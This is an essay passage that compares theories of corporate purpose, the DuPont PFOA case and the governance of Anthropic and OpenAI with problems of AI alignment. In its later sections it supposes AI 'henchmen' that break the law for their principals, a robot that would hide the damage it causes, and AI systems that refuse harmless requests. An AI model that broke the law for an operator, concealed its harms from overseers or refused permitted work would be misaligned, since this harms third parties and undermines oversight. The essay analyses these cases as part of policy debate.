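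Monitoring managers requires a standard to judge them by. In *Value Maximization, Stakeholder Theory, and the Corporate Objective Function*, first published in 2001, Jensen argued that a manager with several objectives in effect has none. Suppose closing an old factory would add $5 million to profits and eliminate 100 jobs. A manager told to maximize both profits and employment can't do both, and she has no rule for choosing between them. She can defend either decision by claiming it served one of her goals.

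Jensen's solution, enlightened value maximization, lets managers pay close attention to stakeholders but has them settle every trade-off by choosing what most increases the company's long-run value. The board could instead tell the manager to count each job as worth $60,000, in which case she would keep the factory open, or $40,000, in which case she would close it. She lacked an exchange rate between her goals, and a manager can pursue several goals if someone is willing to set one.

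In *Corporate Governance* (Tirole 2000), published in *Econometrica* in 2001, the economist Jean Tirole is more sympathetic to stakeholders. He defines corporate governance as the design of institutions that make managers take stakeholders' welfare into account. But he finds three obstacles to a "stakeholder society", in which managers have a broad mission and stakeholders share control.

Managers who had to serve everyone the company affects, rather than only its owners, would lack a clear mission. Owners can tie a manager's pay to profits or the share price, but no comparable figure measures the combined welfare of workers, customers and neighbours. It is therefore hard to reward a manager for serving them all, and a manager who performs badly can usually point to some group that benefited. Shared control would also cause deadlock when, for example, workers and investors disagreed about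 closing a factory.

The remaining obstacle is that companies might be unable to promise investors enough money. Tirole's model has an entrepreneur with savings of *A* and a project that costs *I*. It pays *R* if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is *p*ₕ if she works hard and *p*ₗ if she doesn't, but slacking gives her a private benefit *B*. To make hard work worthwhile, she must get at least *B*/(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ) from a success. Investors can have only what is left, so they will finance the project only if

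*p*ₕ[*R* − *B*/(*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ)] ≥ *I* − *A*

Suppose a project costs $100,000 and pays $150,000 if it succeeds. Hard work raises the chance of success from 40 to 80 per cent, but slacking is worth $20,000 to the entrepreneur. She will work hard only if she gets at least $50,000 from a success, which leaves at most $100,000 for investors. An 80 per cent chance of $100,000 is worth $80,000, so if she has $25,000 of her own, investors will lend her the other $75,000.

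Now suppose the workers share control and protect jobs in a way that reduces the payoff from a success to $140,000. The investors' share is then worth only $72,000, so they refuse to lend. The project never starts, even though its expected revenue of $112,000 still exceeds its cost, and the workers lose the jobs they wanted to protect.

Tirole says that shareholder value leads to biased decisions because investors in control may ignore how those decisions affect others, and he doesn't conclude that only shareholders matter. Economists who favour shareholder value implicitly assume that contracts and laws protect workers, customers and neighbours well, and that investors would be poorly protected if someone else had control. He notes that no one had worked out this argument in detail.

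Bebchuk and Tallarita (2020) think stakeholder governance could harm the people it is meant to help, because it would make corporate leaders less accountable to shareholders and raise false hopes that delay laws offering real protection.

### When the owners want more than money

Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, accept that managers should serve shareholders but deny that shareholders want only money. People pay extra for electric cars and free-range chicken. Someone who would spend $100 to prevent $120 worth of pollution would probably want a company she partly owns to do the same.

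Friedman would let the company earn as much as it can and let its shareholders spend the money on good causes. This works if the shareholders can repair the damage as cheaply as the company could have prevented it. In one of Hart and Zingales's examples, a company can either make $150 and cause $60 worth of pollution, or make $100 and cause none. Prevention therefore costs $50. Suppose the company pollutes, and its shareholders spend the extra $50 on cleaning up. The table shows the result for various hypothetical clean-up costs.

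| Cost of removing $1 worth of damage | Damage removed with $50 | Damage left |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | $60 (with $20 to spare) | $0 |
| $1 | $50 | $10 |
| $2 | $25 | $35 |
| Removal is impossible | $0 | $60 |

Friedman's separation of profit from ethics works here if removing a dollar's worth of damage costs about 83 cents or less, but if it costs more, preventing the damage is better. Hart and Zingales mention Walmart's sale of high-capacity gun magazines. Shareholders who worry about mass shootings could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but this might do less good than Walmart not selling the magazines.

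The separation does work for charity, because shareholders can usually give money away as well as the company can. It also works if the government charges companies for the harm they do, as Pigou proposed, because the clean method is then more profitable.

Without such a charge, the choice depends on how much shareholders care about the damage. Let λ be the weight a shareholder gives to a dollar of damage, like Mark's *a* in the calculation about his recommender. She votes for the clean method if 100 > 150 − 60λ, so λ must be above 5/6.

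Even if shareholders would vote this way, their company may end up polluting. Suppose it is worth $100 if it stays clean and $150 if it pollutes. A bidder who cares only about money offers $120 for the clean company, and says that once he has a majority he will force out the remaining shareholders at $110. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision won't change the outcome, so she sells at the higher price. The bidder then switches to the dirty method and gains $30. Nobody has a financial reason to do the reverse, because buying the polluter for $150 and cleaning it up would lose $50.

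Hart and Zingales call this "amoral drift". They think it is weaker than it used to be, because American law now discourages two-price offers, and common takeover defences effectively force bidders to win a vote. But it can continue if managers believe they have a duty to maximize financial returns. Martin Shkreli reportedly cited such a duty after his company raised the price of the drug Daraprim fifty-fold. Hart and Zingales say he was wrong, and that he could have left the price unchanged without fearing a lawsuit.

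They want companies to put such questions to a shareholder vote. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* adds that a vote would ease Friedman's worry about self-interested managers, because managers would no longer choose the social goals alone. A vote wouldn't fully satisfy Friedman, who also objected to activist shareholders making other shareholders contribute to causes against their will.

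Hart and Zingales are mainly complaining about a failure of what Korinek and Balwit call direct alignment. Managers who maximize the share price are working towards the wrong goal, much as an AI system does when its operator specifies one thing she wants and forgets the rest. Correcting this would help society only as far as shareholders care about society. People who breathe the pollution but own no shares have no vote, and if most shareholders have a λ of 0.5, they will vote to pollute even though the dirty method leaves society as a whole $10 worse off.

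### Is an AI system like a manager?

Each position has a rough counterpart for AI.

| | What managers should do | Counterpart for AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Berle | Serve shareholders until someone can enforce a wider duty. | Serve the operator until people can reliably check whether a system serves society. |
| Dodd | Accept social responsibilities without waiting for a law. | Respect social norms even when neither the law nor the operator requires it. |
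| Friedman | Serve the owners within the rules of the game. | Serve the operator within the law, and leave other externalities to legislators. |
| Jensen | Use a single criterion for trade-offs. | Pursue one objective, or several with explicit weights. |
| Tirole | Take on a wider mission only with suitable incentives and controls. | Take on a social goal only if people can measure how well the system pursues it. |
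| Hart and Zingales | Pursue what shareholders want, including their ethical aims. | Pursue what the operator cares about, and not only a figure such as revenue. |

Berle distrusted managers because they had interests of their own. A manager who wants a jet can use a vague duty to society as an excuse. If developers can keep self-interest out of an AI system, it would have no use for such an excuse, so giving it a broad mission would be safer than giving one to a manager. But if training had given the system tendencies that nobody chose, a broad mission would make them harder to notice, because people could mistake a strange decision for a considered trade-off.

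Parts of Jensen's and Tirole's arguments apply even to unselfish agents. A perfectly honest manager would still need to know how much a job is worth, and so would an AI system. Developers don't have to motivate a system with bonuses, but they do need a way to score its behaviour during training. If nobody can measure the welfare of everyone affected, developers can't train a system to promote it any more easily than a board can pay a manager to do so. And just as investors are reluctant to finance shared control, customers may pay less for an AI system that sometimes puts other people first.

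Friedman's complaint about unelected officials also applies to AI developers. Suppose a landlord asks an AI system for the highest legal rent his tenants will pay, and it recommends a lower one because its developer trained it to treat high rents as unfair. The developer has in effect taxed the landlord for the tenants' benefit. A developer could do this to millions of customers at once, whereas an executive can do it only with his own company's money.

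Shareholder primacy relies on managers' consciences more than its supporters usually say. Friedman accepts that an executive's conscience may lead him to refuse to work for certain companies, or to resign. In *Director Accountability*, Stout and Blair (2001) cite social science evidence that people often consider others' interests, and suggest that directors may be trustworthy even without explicit incentives.

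A company that wants to dump poison in a river needs someone to give the order, someone to drive the lorry and someone to falsify the accounts. Any of them may refuse or tell a journalist. If obedient AI systems did these jobs, the company would need far fewer willing people. An AI system that pursued profit as Friedman's doctrine asks, but ignored the rules of the game, would therefore be more dangerous than a human executive who did the same.

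Human conscience is unreliable, and many companies have found employees willing to break the law. Developers could train AI systems to refuse more consistently than people do, although every copy of a badly trained system might refuse the same harmless requests. Refusing also does less good if a competitor will do the job. Hart and Zingales raise this problem, without solving it, for a company that would lose its customers to a dirtier rival if it chose the clean method.

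### Why directors may not break the law for profit

Managers also have a legal duty that limits what they may do for shareholders. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, people may form a corporation only for lawful purposes. In a 2011 case about Massey Energy, whose coal mine had exploded the year before and killed 29 miners, a Delaware judge wrote that the state does not charter lawbreakers. A director who knowingly makes the company break the law violates her duty of loyalty, even if she does it to make money for the shareholders. The company's charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for knowing violations of the law.

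Fines alone may not deter a company from causing harm. Suppose a chemical company can save $10 million by dumping waste that does $30 million of harm. The fine is $30 million, but the authorities catch only one offender in five. The expected fine is $6 million, so a manager who cares only about expected profit will dump the waste, for an expected gain of $4 million.

The fine would have to exceed $50 million to deter her, and reach $150 million for the company to expect to pay for all the harm. If the company is worth only $40 million, it can't pay either amount, and limited liability protects the shareholders' other property. The duty not to break the law rules out dumping whatever the fine. It also applies to the people likely to know about the dumping before any inspector does.

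In 1982 Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel argued that managers should break some economic regulations when doing so is profitable, because the penalty is the price society sets for breaking them. This makes sense if the penalty reflects both the harm and the chance of escaping detection. But lawmakers often mean to forbid the conduct rather than charge for it, and a company can't tell which they meant from the size of the fine.

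Whatever the size of the fine, shareholders also can't authorize a manager to dump the waste, because they have no right to dump it themselves. The same principle applies to agents outside companies. In American law, an agent's duty to obey covers only lawful instructions. An employee has no duty to forge a document for her employer, so she isn't choosing the public over him when she refuses.

An AI system that refuses to write a fraudster's letters fails at direct alignment by Korinek and Balwit's definition, but under the rule for human agents it has served him as fully as anyone could be required to. Developers could therefore aim for loyal AI systems without aiming for systems that obey every order. Even Friedman, who wanted managers to serve only the owners, would have no objection to that aim.

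The case for such a limit may be stronger for AI. Directors who break the law may have to pay damages or go to prison, but nobody can fine or imprison an AI system, so the threat of punishment can deter only the people who build or use it. An AI system that searches thousands of possible plans for the most profitable one is also likely to find laws that the authorities rarely enforce. This leaves open whether developers should build the limit into the system or governments should rely on punishing operators.

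The directors' duty also leaves room for judgment because it forbids only knowing violations. Directors may act when the law is unclear, or challenge a regulation in court. An AI system would be less useful than a good lawyer if it refused everything of doubtful legality, but it would hardly be limited at all if it treated every doubt as permission.

The duty also protects people only as well as the law does. It does not address legal harm, such as the polarization that Mark's recommender causes. In a country where the law requires people to report heretics to the police, the duty would give an AI system no reason to refuse to report them.

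## What happened when companies adopted a social purpose?

In 1984, DuPont executives learned that PFOA (also called C8), a toxic chemical the company used to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia, had reached the neighbours' drinking water. In *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, Shapira and Zingales (2026) reconstruct what the executives did next from internal documents that came out in later lawsuits. They argue that DuPont probably served its shareholders well by continuing to pollute.

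### The price of an incinerator

By then DuPont knew that PFOA was toxic, did not break down in the environment and built up in human blood. The company had monitored the babies of seven employees who worked with PFOA while pregnant, and two had eye and nostril defects. The heads of its business units understood that the legal and medical departments wanted to stop using PFOA. They kept using it, more than doubled production, and decided against an incinerator that would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run.

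The table gives Shapira and Zingales's estimates for the three options, in 1984 values.

| Option | Cost to DuPont | Harm to people nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using PFOA | About $1.1 billion in lost profits | None from new emissions |
| Keep using it and build the incinerator | $18.8 million | Much reduced |
| Keep using it without an incinerator | About $100 million if caught | At least $369 million |

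The estimate of harm is deliberately low. It covers only six diseases among the 70,000 people most exposed and leaves out environmental damage.

DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements and related costs, most of it in 2005 and 2017. About $100 million invested in 1984 at the Treasury bill rate of 9.8 per cent a year would have grown enough to cover all of this. DuPont's expected liability in 1984 was therefore $100 million multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Polluting cost less than the $18.8 million incinerator if that chance was below 19 per cent.

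Nobody knows what chance the executives had in mind, but Shapira and Zingales think it was below 19 per cent, because it took several strokes of luck to hold DuPont to account. The farmers who first sued found a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. One of DuPont's own lawyers had written candid emails without realizing that opponents could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just begun to let people claim the cost of medical monitoring before they could prove injury. The plaintiffs' lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of 65,000 people, which linked PFOA to the six diseases. If these four events were independent and each had an even chance, all four would happen about 6 per cent of the time.

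That calculation is limited evidence because it covers only the way the lawyers succeeded, and someone might have exposed DuPont in another way. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the US Environmental Protection Agency let chemical companies report risks late without full penalties. It received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years, so companies had clearly been withholding a lot of information about risks.

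The 19 per cent figure also leaves out any loss of reputation. If the executives had expected a scandal to cost them another $100 million in lost business, polluting would have paid only if the chance of getting caught was below about 9 per cent. The documents also don't clearly show that anyone consciously decided to harm the neighbours. The memo on the 1984 meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure at low levels was not a health hazard, although it omitted key details about PFOA. So while there is a strong case that polluting was a profitable gamble, it is less clear that the executives saw it that way.

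### Why nothing stopped it

Lawsuits, regulation and the fear of a scandal all have flaws, but people expect one to work when another fails. In a survey cited by Shapira and Zingales, 47 per cent of leading financial economists denied that maximizing profits creates significant negative externalities, and only 30 per cent thought it does. At DuPont all three safeguards failed, largely because the company knew far more about PFOA than anyone outside it.

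This delayed the lawsuits. In 1991 DuPont's scientists asked for money to study the effects of exposure, and executives decided to "do the study after we are sued". Delay was worth a lot to the company. If it had paid ten years earlier, its liability would have been worth $255 million in 1984, and polluting would have been profitable only if the chance of getting caught was below 7.4 per cent.

Regulators also depended on DuPont for information. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 treated chemicals already in use as safe unless the regulator had evidence of substantial risk, and most of that evidence had to come from the manufacturers. When DuPont found PFOA above its own safety limit of 1 part per billion, it adopted a limit of 150 parts per billion. It also hired former regulators to deal with their old colleagues.

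As for reputation, critical press coverage began only in 2003, according to Shapira and Zingales's 2017 summary of their research. Most of the people involved in the decision had died or retired by then, and journalists didn't name the few who were still working.

DuPont had a reputation for social purpose. Admirers praised its chief executives as environmental visionaries, and a former chief justice of Delaware credited the company with treating workers and communities better than most. It did protect some of them, moving women out of the PFOA unit after the birth defects and setting very low exposure limits for its employees. But the 1984 memo contains no discussion of what level would be safe for the neighbours.

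Shareholders would have needed only a little concern for others to choose differently. If the incinerator had prevented all $369 million of harm, a shareholder who was certain that nobody would ever find out would still have wanted it, as long as she valued preventing each dollar of harm to others at more than about five cents (18.8/369). If it had prevented only half the harm, the threshold would have been about ten cents.

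Shapira and Zingales nevertheless doubt that a shareholder vote would have helped, because DuPont would probably not have told its shareholders what it knew, and one large shareholder had too much money at stake. Giving up PFOA would have cost more than $1 billion, so the large shareholder's stake is a convincing reason to doubt a vote on that, but it is less convincing for a vote on the incinerator. The lack of information applies to both votes, because shareholders can't act on their concern for people downstream if they don't know what is in the water.

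### A promise from 181 chief executives

The Business Roundtable is an association of the heads of large American companies. From 1997 it officially held that corporations exist principally to serve shareholders. In August 2019 it issued a new statement that committed its signatories to deliver value to customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well. Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, count 181 chief executives who signed it.

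Fortune (2021) reports that Reuters called the statement "a bombshell" and that most of the press agreed. Luca Enriques, a professor of corporate law at Oxford, thought a promise to deliver value to everybody was too generic to benefit anybody. Zingales called it "a marketing ploy with no real bite".

The law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita looked for signs that the signatories meant to change anything. In *‘Stakeholder’ Capitalism Seems Mostly for Show* (2020), they reported that chief executives had signed without their boards' approval, though a chief executive who wanted to give the company a new purpose would presumably ask the board first. They also pointed out that many of the companies were incorporated in Delaware, where the law may require directors to put shareholders first. Neither the Roundtable nor these companies addressed the conflict.

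Bebchuk and Tallarita then reviewed documents from more than 130 of the companies. According to Board Agenda (2021), they found that little had changed, and concluded that the statement was "for show" and had served to head off government intervention. If so, their findings support their earlier warning about false hopes.

This evidence is indirect. Corporate documents don't show how workers or neighbours fared, and a chief executive can start paying suppliers on time without a board vote. A company that already treated people well could also have signed honestly and had nothing to change. That is a fair defence of the signatories, but it would mean the statement didn't change what they did.

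Another defence of a social purpose is that it often pays for itself, because companies that treat people well find it easier to attract staff, customers and investors. But in those cases a manager who cares only about shareholders would treat people well too, so a social purpose matters when it costs money. DuPont's case shows that harming people can be profitable for decades if the harm is slow, scattered and hard to prove.

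Some critics also feared that chief executives would use the statement to benefit themselves while claiming to protect others, which was Berle's worry in 1932. A problem at least as serious is that the statement gave workers no rights. A worker whose employer signed it and then cut her health insurance has no claim against anyone.

### Writing the purpose into law

A public benefit corporation makes a firmer commitment. It writes a public purpose into its charter, and its directors have a legal duty to consider that purpose. In Delaware, they must balance it against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people the company materially affects.

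The difference could matter in a takeover. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis argues that Twitter's directors would have had to sell to Elon Musk even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum. His offer was far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered users, but they might still have sold, since a duty to balance interests doesn't set how much each should count.

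Enforcement is also limited. Delaware's statute lets shareholders sue if directors fail to balance the three interests. At a listed company, the shareholders who sue must own at least 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Customers and neighbours can't sue. Shareholders who qualify may have little reason to sue, because they would be paying lawyers to enforce a duty that might lower the value of their shares. Directors are also fairly safe if they were well informed and had no personal interest in the decision, because a court would not ask whether it would have struck the same balance.

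There is little evidence on whether public benefit corporations behave differently from other companies. Few have listed shares. Those that do include the glasses retailer Warby Parker, the insurer Lemonade, and the software company Veeva Systems, which converted in 2021, eight years after it went public. Even good results from such companies would be hard to interpret, because a company that volunteers for a social duty may have cared about it already, or may expect the duty to cost it little.

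### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, is now testing that legal form at a much larger scale. It listed its shares on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

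In addition to the directors' duty, Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and are meant to include experts in AI safety and national security. The Trust uses a special share to elect directors. The seven co-founders hold another special share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, so public investors can't outvote them on those matters even if all the investors vote together.

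The Tech Portal says that the Trust elects four of the seven directors, which would give it a majority. But Boston 25 News reports that the Trust elects three, and that the other shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect another three. The Trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. In a serious dispute, each side could count on three directors, and the seventh, whom both had accepted, might decide the result.

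The Trust's power is also indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes that the Trust can't dismiss the chief executive itself and would have to elect directors willing to do so. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the prospectus by the commentator thezvi, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

Neither special share pays its holders anything, which makes sense if the aim is to separate control from profit. But the founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million for each of them, including some stock options, or about $20 billion each at the offer price of $83. If they keep their promise to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, each would still have about $4 billion in shares. A higher share price would also give them more to donate, so even a generous founder has a reason to want one.

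This arrangement protects Anthropic's managers from shareholders who want quicker profits, which gives them room to pursue a social purpose. It also makes them hard to remove if they stop pursuing it. The Trust is an attempt at the "enforceable scheme of responsibilities" that Berle wanted, but the founders keep enough power to resist it.

This balance will change as the founders leave. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most of them have left and their special share has lapsed, the board will split into three groups of directors who serve three-year terms. A hostile buyer would then need years to replace them all. The Trust should also gain influence, although thezvi thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

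Commercial pressure comes from contracts as well as shareholders. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within a year. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion. Its $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments can cover what is due within a year, but it can pay the rest only if it grows very quickly or raises more money. A board that wanted to delay a profitable model for safety reasons would have to consider these contracts no matter who elected it.

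Anthropic warns investors that it may delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. It is less clear how far it would go alone. According to thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators even if its rivals don't, but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. That is a reasonable position for a company that expects to lose customers to less careful rivals. It also means that the company's purpose can't replace a rule that binds everyone.

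### OpenAI and the attorneys general

OpenAI began as a charity and later ran its business through a subsidiary that the charity controlled. In October 2025 it turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could set conditions on the change because state attorneys general supervise charities and their assets.

Under those conditions, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. When the directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns. A safety committee of the charity can halt the release of a model. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before significantly changing its governance.

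On paper, this is stricter than a duty to balance interests, because directors can't trade safety against profit. It also involves public officials who own no shares. In practice, its effect depends largely on who decides whether a question is about safety. If directors treat the release date of a new model as a commercial matter, the stricter rule doesn't apply. Nearly the same people sat on both boards when the conversion took effect, so the charity would often have been checking its own directors' decisions.

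| Commitment | What it requires | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Business Roundtable statement | Deliver value to all stakeholders. | Nobody |
| Public benefit corporation | Balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected and the public purpose. | Shareholders with large enough holdings |
| Anthropic's Trust | Keep to the company's mission. | The trustees, by replacing the directors they elect |
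| OpenAI's 2025 conditions | Consider only the mission on safety and security. | The OpenAI Foundation and two state attorneys general |

### Who would find out?

Everyone in the last column needs to know what the company is doing. DuPont's neighbours had legal rights but couldn't use them until they knew about PFOA.

Court rulings have made ignorance a weaker excuse for directors. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose board had not discussed food safety. Shapira and Zingales explain that courts now expect boards to monitor "mission critical" risks, and that missing records can count against directors instead of protecting them. Safety is surely as central to a company that builds powerful AI as to one that makes ice cream. But in 2025 Delaware's legislature narrowed shareholders' right to company information, which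 makes such suits harder to bring.

A stock market listing should lead a company to disclose more. Gadinis expects investors to ask Anthropic many questions, and the company to answer them partly because it wants their trust. But investors mostly ask about things that affect the share price. DuPont was publicly traded throughout the PFOA affair, and its shareholders learned of it no sooner than anyone else.

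Shapira and Zingales argue that higher fines alone could make matters worse by giving companies more reason to suppress what they know. They propose instead to reward employees who reveal what a company is hiding, and to tax settlements that keep evidence secret. These proposals apply well to AI developers, because a company's own staff are usually the first to see a worrying test result.

Knowing how a company behaved isn't enough to tell whether it has served society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people in Silicon Valley are so convinced they are doing good that they may not ask how to measure it. This is the measurement problem that Tirole raised, and sincere boards face it as much as cynical ones. A narrower promise, such as never releasing a model before outsiders have tested it for particular dangers, would be easier to check than a promise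 to benefit humanity.

The comparison with DuPont has limits. Lawsuits and bad publicity work better against the AI failures that are sudden and public. The PFOA case is more relevant to harms that build up slowly and have many possible causes. If Mark's recommender gradually made voters more hostile, for example, no voter could prove how much of the hostility came from his company.

Unlike a social purpose, regulation binds careless companies as well as careful ones. But the 1976 Act shows that a regulator can fail when it depends on the companies it regulates for evidence. In 2016 Congress changed the law to require the regulator to assess existing chemicals as well as new ones. An AI regulator that relied only on developers' own safety reports would start with the weakness that Congress took 40 years to fix.

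## Should society's norms bind the operator or be built into the AI?

Society can order the company that runs an AI system to prevent certain harms, or it can require that the system itself refuse to cause them, even when the company tells it to. The second option is possible because an AI system can follow some rules, whereas rules about a chemical such as PFOA can bind only the people who make, use or dump it.

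### Two routes for a norm

Korinek and Balwit describe two ways to apply society's norms to AI. In the first, society imposes norms on operators, who must make their AI systems comply. A civilian may not program a robot to kill someone, for example, because a civilian may not kill. Until recently, society governed AI only this way. In the second, society keeps these norms for operators and also imposes some directly on AI systems.

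Norms that bind the operator are enough if the operator is perfectly aligned with society's norms and the AI system is perfectly aligned with the operator. A lender who wants to turn away black applicants fails the first condition. Ted's screener fails the second, because it is biased and he wants fair hiring.

A norm on the system can help in both cases. It limits what the lender can do and makes him easier to catch. It was hard to establish whether individual loan officers were biased, as Korinek and Balwit point out, but an inspector can test an algorithm by giving it thousands of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's race. For someone like Ted, who means well but lacks experience, the norm works as a set of best practices.

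Both conditions require perfection, so at least one will nearly always fail. Imposing norms on AI systems could therefore do some good almost anywhere, but each norm also has drawbacks. Imposing a norm on software also means requiring some person or company, usually the developer, to build it in. In practice, governments choose between holding people responsible for what their systems do and telling them how to build the systems.

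### The available instruments

Korinek and Balwit list several instruments, most of which act on operators:

- Impact assessments: governments routinely require environmental assessments for projects such as motorways, airports and oil pipelines. Similar assessments for AI could reveal harms that an operator hasn't noticed or would rather hide.
- Informal norms: employees, customers and shareholders can put pressure on a company, and many AI companies have written codes of ethics. This pressure works only through the people in the company.
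- Bans and mandates: a government can forbid some uses, such as weapons that kill without human oversight, or set minimum standards of safety.
- Rights that people can enforce in court.
- Taxes and subsidies: these suit activities that do some good in moderation. A tax on tracking people could reduce it without ending it, and the government could pay the revenue to the people tracked.

Anderljung and Korinek (2024), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, add liability for reckless decisions to release a system, though they expect this would require new laws. They compare AI with aviation, where regulators approve an aeroplane before it flies and also set rules for pilots, maintenance, passengers and landing. Society can likewise regulate both the AI and its operator, but deciding which rules to build into the AI is harder.

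### Instructions leave things out

One argument for building norms into the AI applies even when the operator is decent and has good engineers. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares an AI system's reward function, which scores its actions, to a contract between a principal and a human agent. The ideal contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every possible situation, but economists and lawyers have long known that nobody can write one.

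Even a simple contract like "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People can't foresee everything, it takes effort to work out and write down what they do foresee, and courts can't verify some of the facts that matter. People may also sensibly leave a question open until they know more. Designers of reward functions have similar difficulties, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard badly specified rewards as routine rather than as accidents.

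Suppose a worker's contract pays her for each box she carries across a room, and one day there is a vase in her path. She walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases. A robot that learned the same job in an empty room, and earns points only for moving boxes, knocks the vase over.

The worker does better because her contract also has implied terms, which courts and custom supply. She expects that if she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Her employer can hire her without listing everything she mustn't break, because both of them know how other people would judge her. But the norms that bind the robot's operator don't bind the robot, so he may respect every social norm and still own a robot that breaks things.

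Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think programming the robot with society's norms is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because norms depend heavily on context. If the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody will care about the vase. But the patients may care very much if the vase is sacred and they believe that breaking it will anger the gods.

They propose instead that an AI system learn to predict what its community would judge wrong, and count such acts as losses. This differs from learning the user's preferences, because the system has to learn about a group. It also differs from predicting punishment, because a system that avoided only what people would notice might break the vase and hide the pieces, while one that counted the act as a loss whether or not anyone noticed would have no reason to hide them.

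Nobody had built such a system in 2018. Language models have since learned a lot about what people approve of, which makes the proposal more practical. But a system that follows social preferences would also learn bad norms, and it would have no clear guide where people disagree.

### Agents that break the law for their owners

Operators who intend harm are a separate problem. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) consider AI agents that can do any computer task as well as a human expert. They call an agent loyal if it consistently acts for its principal's benefit and follows the principal's instructions. The developer of a loyal agent must still decide whether it will break the law when doing so would serve the principal. A "law-following AI" refuses, while an "AI henchman" breaks the law when it expects its principal to gain.

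If courts made owners pay for their agents' wrongs, a good henchman would be careful to avoid wrongs that are easy to detect and trace, but it would still commit the others.

Liability is even weaker in government, because legal immunities often protect officials and the state. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that AI henchmen would follow unlawful orders more readily than human officials do, which would make a government staffed largely by such AIs much more prone to tyranny.

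They therefore want the law to give AI agents duties but no rights, and to require developers to design agents that obey the law even when their principals order otherwise. In the riskiest settings, anyone who wanted to use an agent would first have to show that it follows the law. Company directors already have a similar limit on their loyalty. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, quotes its reasoning that agency law assumed agents had their own duty to obey the law, which stopped principals from profiting by pushing harms onto others. If AI agents have no such duty, principals could again profit this way by delegating to them.

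Earlier writers imagined engineers translating a few laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because AI systems can read statutes, look up cases and consult a lawyer on hard questions. They also argue that laws from a democratic legislature are a more legitimate standard than values chosen another way.

Their claim is narrower than the title suggests. They care most about central parts of criminal and constitutional law and about basic tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence. They accept that an agent might sometimes do something that may turn out to be illegal, and they are unsure when the requirement makes sense outside high-stakes work such as government. On these terms, a rule against forging evidence is much easier to defend than a rule that an assistant must never help anyone park illegally.

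Existing laws may also fit AI systems badly. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) notes that some acts are harmless when people do them but damaging when AI systems do them faster or on a larger scale. For example, large numbers of trading agents could learn to get around rules that prevent people from manipulating markets. Many crimes depend on the offender's intent, and it is unclear how to apply that test to software.

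### What people ask machines to do

People who worry about AI henchmen assume that people will ask AI systems to do things they wouldn't do themselves, and that the systems will agree. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested both assumptions in 13 experiments.

In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls and received one cent for each point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The others delegated the reports to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

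| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported each roll themselves. | About 95% |
| They wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2". | About 75% |
| They chose one of three sets of example reports to train the program. | About 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". | About 15% |

Someone who turns a dial towards profit can tell herself that she didn't ask the program to lie, which she can't plausibly do after writing "if the die shows 2, report 6". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the percentages among those who did were nearly the same as in the first.

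The last figure is easy to misread because it counts as honest only people who set the dial all the way to "maximize accuracy". Anyone who moved it a single notch away counted as a partial cheat, even if they thought they were striking a reasonable balance. The main findings still held when the researchers used the size of the reports instead.

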